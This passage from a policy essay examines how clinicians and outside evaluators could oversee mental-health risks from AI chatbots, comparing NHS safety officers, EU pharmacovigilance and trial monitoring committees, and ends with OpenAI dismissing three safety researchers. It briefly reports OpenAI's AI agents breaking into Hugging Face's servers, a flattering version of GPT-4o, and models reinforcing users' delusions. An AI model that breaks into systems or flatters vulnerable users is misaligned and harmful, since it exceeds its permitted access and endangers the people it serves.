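| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Strong: no fee, but free computing | Partial: limited to OpenAI's own alignment tests | Weak: OpenAI approves staff and requests | Partial: OpenAI can seek redactions | Partial: OpenAI has cool-off rules, but both sides plan a follow-up |
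| Anthropic's grants | Weak: Anthropic pays | Partial: researchers design tests on Anthropic's subject | Partial: models, with no promise of users' conversations | Strong: researchers publish openly | Partial: they may want another grant |
| Health Effects Institute | Partial: government and industry share the cost | Strong: a scientific committee chooses | Mostly strong: scientists can measure air without car makers' help | Strong: a separate committee reviews the results | Mostly strong: no single company controls future grants |
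| Meta's election studies | Partial: Meta paid for data but not for academics | Partial: Meta knew far more about what they could ask | Weak: Meta's staff handled the raw data | Mostly strong: academics had the final say | Partial: Meta controlled access to any sequel |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because one weak part can undo several strong ones. Meta's academics controlled their papers, but that control did not give them the information they lacked about the algorithm.

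When the evidence is private, access to it is the hardest part of an evaluation to make independent. Researchers who probe a model without permission also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review of the conditions for outside testing. This risk has led to calls for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. If a psychiatrist posed as a suicidal teenager to test a chatbot, a safe harbour would protect her from legal action by the company, but it would not give her access to real teenagers' conversations.

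### Pooled money and audit levels

Under several proposals, developers would still fund evaluations, but no company would pay its evaluator directly. In one, published by Tech Policy Press, the leading developers would pool their contributions in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. The fund could start quickly because it needs no new law. But companies could leave whenever they liked, and because the fund would begin inside an industry body, it would be hard to convince people that the industry did not run it.

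Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring AI companies to pay for outside evaluations. A separate administrator would collect the money, and a committee with fixed terms would assign evaluators to companies. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn the same whether they found many failures or none. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use.

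A developer's power to choose its evaluator may threaten independence even more than the fee it pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their investments, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Suppose every evaluator is honest but has a 20% chance of passing a chatbot that most clinicians would consider unsafe. If a developer can privately try five evaluators who judge independently and publish only the best report, it has a 67% chance of getting a pass.

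Under a compulsory fund, the developer would get one evaluator and could not hide the result. But the fund's independence would depend on the committee that assigns the work, and developers would have reason to court its members. Evaluators would also still come from the same small community. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often share friends, past employers and ideas about which risks matter. They recommend barring people with shares in a company from evaluating it, and stopping evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. Most of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI and might receive assignments from the fund, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not to reject it.

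A pooled fund could work particularly well for clinicians, because many thousands of psychiatrists and psychologists have no ties to any developer. The committee could draw on them instead of the few dozen who already advise AI companies, and could include both those who favour asking directly about suicide and those who favour a quick referral. The report would then include their disagreements, regardless of whom the company had recruited.

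Another 2026 proposal defines four *AI Assurance Levels* for how thoroughly an auditor has checked a developer's claims. They range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels would make it harder for a developer to present a quick review as a full inspection, but they don't show which risks the auditor examined. Kalkar and colleagues point out that most current plans for independent verification focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. An auditor could therefore reach the highest level on a developer's defences against rogue AI agents without reading any conversations with suicidal users.

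## Clinicians with legal duties and powers

Staff psychiatrists, council members and outside evaluators all depend on a developer's goodwill for a job, a hearing or access to data. A few roles in medicine depend on it less, because a law, a standard or a trial protocol sets out what the person must do and what the company must show them. England's clinical safety officers, the European Union's drug-safety officers and the committees that monitor clinical trials could be models for AI developers.

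In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a new model to 5% of its users for a week before the full launch. Clinicians check 1,000 conversations from each model in which a user seems delusional, and find that the new model reinforced the delusion in 60 and the old model in 40. If the developer has a billion weekly users, and they show possible signs of psychosis or mania at the rate OpenAI reported in 2025, about 35,000 people in the trial group will show such signs that week. If each of them has one conversation in which they seem delusional, the new model will reinforce about 700 more delusions than the old one would have, and about 14,000 more a week after the full launch.

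Two equally safe models would differ this much by chance about 4% of the time, so the head of product could reasonably ask for more data. Somebody has to decide whether to delay the launch to collect it.

### England's clinical safety officers

A company that makes software for the National Health Service (NHS) in England is expected to follow the DCB0129 standard. A companion standard, DCB0160, applies to the hospital or clinic that installs the product. Under both, each organisation must appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician with training in risk management.

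The officer oversees a *hazard log*, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious each problem is, and what the company has done about it. She also oversees the *safety case*, which is the argument, based on this evidence, that the product is safe enough to use. The company has to keep both up to date as the product changes.

One hazard of a chatbot might be that it agrees with a user's delusion. After the bad test result, the officer would have to raise her estimate of how likely that is. Her safety case would then fail unless the engineers fixed the problem or she could justify accepting it. She can refuse to approve the safety case, but the company's top management decides whether to release the product. Her refusal still gives her some influence, because NHS organisations are not supposed to buy a product without a safety case.

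Many NHS organisations use digital products that lack the required safety documents. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, which reported 14,747 installations of digital products. Where the organisations gave enough data, only 17% of installations had safety documents under both standards, and 70% had none. Some of the undocumented products may be safe, but no central body checks compliance, so nobody knows which ones. Thirteen organisations had documents for everything they used, including one with 50 products, so full documentation is manageable.

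Officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. They may then have to challenge senior managers during a purchase or a rush to finish a product. Oskrochi and colleagues recommend more training and dedicated posts. They draw partly on their own practice in clinical safety, so they have a professional interest in that recommendation, but the counts came from the NHS organisations.

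The legal duty is also weaker than it sounds, because health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Recent changes to the law allow future versions to require compliance, including from software suppliers. People in the review's focus groups wanted stronger enforcement and found gaps in the standards' coverage of AI and frequently updated software. The consultation on new versions closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

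### The EU's drug-safety officers

Every company licensed to sell a medicine in the EU must have a *qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of a drug's side effects once it is on sale. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), this person must live and work in the EU, and the company must give regulators her name and contact details. She does not have to be a doctor, but if she isn't, the company must give her access to one.

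Her rights to information are the strongest of the three roles. In draft guidance on the role, the European Medicines Agency expected companies to send her all relevant safety information and let her see anything else she considered relevant, including results from unfinished trials. She should be able to trigger an audit and get information from the side-effects database at any time. In return, she must be reachable by regulators 24 hours a day and make sure the safety data they receive are correct and complete. A psychiatrist at OpenAI may have equally good access, but only if the company allows it.

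The qualified person cannot take a drug off the market herself, though regulators can. Companies must report serious suspected side effects within 15 days and urgent new safety issues within three working days. If the same rules applied to chatbots and the bad test result counted as urgent, a company that confirmed it on a Friday would have to tell the regulator by Wednesday. The qualified person would be responsible for meeting that deadline, even if the head of product wanted to wait.

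A named officer can act only on the information she receives. In 2012, inspectors found that Roche had collected 80,000 reports through a support programme for American patients without evaluating whether they were suspected side effects that it should report to the EU. The reports included 15,161 deaths, and nobody knew whether the drugs had caused any of them, according to Medical Xpress' *Roche probed over faulty drug-safety reporting* (2012). EU law already required Roche to have a qualified person. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake if its customer-support staff didn't pass messages about delusional relatives to its clinicians.

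Roche could have been fined up to $685 million but paid nothing, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. The European Commission closed the case because it was satisfied with the company's fixes, according to the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*. This was lenient, but the inspectors were able to find the reports because the law let them examine the company's records. No inspector has a similar right to check how an AI developer handles complaints about delusions.

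### Committees that monitor clinical trials

The patients and doctors in a blinded drug trial may not notice that the drug is killing people. A *data monitoring committee* can see each group's results while the trial is running. The trial's sponsor (the company or public body responsible for it) appoints the members, who are usually outside clinicians and statisticians. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research, but most large trials of treatments for serious illness have one.

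The committee's charter specifies in advance when it will look at the results and what difference between the groups would lead it to recommend stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but a sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would have to defend itself to regulators and ethics boards.

Holman and Bruner use the example of a heart-rhythm trial that stopped testing two drugs early, in 1989, on its committee's advice. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

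Committees can also make mistakes or have their own conflicts of interest. In late 1999, the committee for a large trial of Vioxx saw that 79 patients on the drug had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. It let the trial continue. Naproxen might have explained the difference by protecting people's hearts, but NPR reported in 2006 that the committee's chairman and his wife had owned shares in Merck, which made Vioxx.

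A monitoring committee is in a stronger position when the company did not appoint it. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee, which a US government institute had set up, warned that the company might have used outdated data. The institute made the warning public the next day, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% within the week. The correction was small, but outsiders learned of the concern quickly because the committee could take it to the institute as well as the company.

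An AI developer could use this method by randomly assigning users to the old or new model and letting an outside committee see the results. The committee would need a strict threshold for raising an alarm. If it compared two equally safe models on fresh conversations every week, and raised an alarm at any difference with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

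In the example, 60 bad answers against 40 would probably not meet a strict threshold. But the committee could ask for 5,000 conversations from each model, and if the rates stayed at 6% and 4%, chance would no longer plausibly explain the difference. A drug trial might need another year to collect that much evidence, but a large chatbot company could collect it in a day or two. The need for more data is therefore a good reason to delay a launch briefly rather than go ahead.

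The table shows what would happen to the finding under each system.

| System | Who must hear about it | By when | Who can stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety officer | Top management, through the safety case | Before release | Top management; a hospital can also refuse to install the product |
| EU qualified person | Medicines regulators | Within three working days, if urgent | The company or the regulators |
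| Data monitoring committee | The trial's sponsor | As its charter sets out | The sponsor, on the committee's advice |
| US developer of a general chatbot today | Usually nobody outside the company | No deadline | Whoever the company chooses |

None of these clinicians has complete power to impose a hold. They have more influence than a company's advisory council mainly because someone outside the company expects them to report and can act on what they say.

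### Would this work for a chatbot?

General chatbots mostly fall outside the rules for medical devices because those rules depend on what the maker intends the product to do. OpenAI, for example, does not sell ChatGPT as a treatment for psychosis. England's standards similarly cover products that help deliver care. They could apply to a chatbot that a hospital gave its patients for support between appointments, but they would not cover those patients' use of ChatGPT at home.

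That boundary could change. According to JCOTS, Florida claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT in a way that leads ordinary consumers to believe it has clinical expertise. If a court agrees, OpenAI may find it harder to argue that ChatGPT has no medical purpose. Lawmakers could also avoid the question by basing a safety officer's duties on how many people use a chatbot, regardless of what its maker says it is for.

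Developers can also object that they update their models too often to give every small change a full safety review. Such reviews would be slow and would delay repairs as well as mistakes. Users benefited in April 2025 because OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that use AI. It can approve a plan for future changes, which the maker can then carry out without a new application. A developer and its safety officer could likewise agree which test scores allow an update to go out automatically and which require her approval. The developer should never need her approval to return to an older, safer model.

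The officer might worry about becoming a scapegoat. If a user dies, the company can blame the clinician who signed the safety case, and she could lose her licence to practise, a risk the head of product does not face. The EU rules partly address this by keeping ultimate responsibility with the company, even when it delegates the work. A developer could go further by requiring any executive who overrules the officer to sign the decision and give reasons.

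Fear of blame could also make the clinician too cautious. Families sue over harmful answers, but few people would sue because a chatbot refused to talk to them when they were lonely. A monitoring committee has an advantage because it sees the benefits as well as the harms. If the new model reinforced more delusions but was much better at recognising suicidal users, the committee could weigh one against the other, or recommend releasing the model only after engineers had fixed the problem with delusions.

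### What chatbot laws require

American chatbot laws regulate the product and mostly leave clinicians out. Utah comes closest to giving them a role. Its 2025 law on mental-health chatbots offers makers a legal defence if they meet several conditions, one of which is involving licensed therapists in development and review. The law does not give the therapists power to stop a release, and it is not aimed at general chatbots.

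California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT can do both, but JCOTS notes concerns that the law's long list of exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots. Companies that the law covers must have and publish a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer people at risk to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

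From July 2027, these companies must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, describing their protocols and stating how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. That number will be hard to interpret. If referrals double, more users may be in crisis, the software may be better at detecting them, or the chatbot may be giving a helpline number to people who are only mildly upset. The reports would be more useful if a named clinician had to explain the change. They also cover only suicide, so a developer could comply fully without disclosing that its new model reinforces delusions more often.

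Several other states have modelled their bills on California's. The 2026 laws generally require reminders that the chatbot is not human, protocols for users in crisis and extra protection for minors. Some also require annual reports on safety or adverse incidents. State attorneys general usually enforce them, often with few staff and no technical agency to help.

A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have gone further but did not pass. It would have given chatbot companies with at least 500,000 monthly users 15 days to report any death, suicide attempt or severe psychiatric emergency that they knew was linked to their product. Fines could have reached $50,000 for each day a report was late. Even this bill would not have covered the finding in the example, because it applied only after someone had come to harm. The reports would have gone to the attorney general, but JCOTS recommends sending such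 reports to the state's health and behavioural health departments instead, where clinicians would be more likely to read them.

### Why the frontier AI laws mostly miss mental health

California, New York and Illinois also have laws on the most powerful AI models, which are mainly concerned with catastrophes and have stricter rules about incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

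A chatbot that reinforced the delusions of thousands of people would probably not meet this definition, even if more than 50 of those people died. Each death would look like a separate incident, and the chatbot would typically have done none of the three listed things.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but it covers the same kind of disaster. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Those audits may not cover mental health either.

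A developer could choose to include mental health in its SB 53 framework. The law forbids large developers from making misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so a promise about delusions would probably be easier to enforce in the framework than in a blog post.

### Protection for staff who object

The narrow definition of catastrophe also limits which employees are protected when they report a problem. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A psychiatrist who works on delusions would probably not qualify for this protection.

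California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. A psychiatrist who told her manager that the company was ignoring its SB 243 suicide protocol would have a good claim to protection. Her claim would be weaker if she reported that a new model reinforced more delusions, because no specific law forbids that. General laws in New York and Illinois also protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it is legal, so her protection could depend on which office she works in.

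OpenAI's contracted reviewers and council members are in an even weaker position because most of these laws protect only employees, although New York's covers some independent contractors. The laws protect reports to managers or public authorities, but generally not conversations with journalists or outside researchers.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed why that last gap may matter a good deal. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None was a clinician, and the dispute did not concern mental health. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Some of the work at issue involved an outside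 organisation that evaluates AI models.

All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Three weeks before the company announced the dismissals, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

A week after the announcement, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they denied leaking to the press and described their cases separately:

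- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says that senior colleagues supported this, that he checked with his managers, and that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents.
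- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had broken clear policies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

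The two sides disagree most plainly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the policies that applied at the time, but it may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and someone who sincerely cares about safety can still mishandle a document. But Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, and talking to METR was his job. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators. That has not happened, since METR was among the organisations OpenAI chose for the embedded assessments it announced in November.

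Even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 might not have protected their conversations with outsiders, because neither METR nor a rival AI company is a public authority.

Korbak and colleagues warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clinicians need such rules at least as much. Hospital psychiatrists routinely ask colleagues elsewhere about difficult cases, with the patients' details removed. A psychiatrist at an AI developer who did the same with an example of a chatbot encouraging a delusion might be breaking her contract. The EU's drug-safety officers face less uncertainty because the law specifies which outsiders they must inform.
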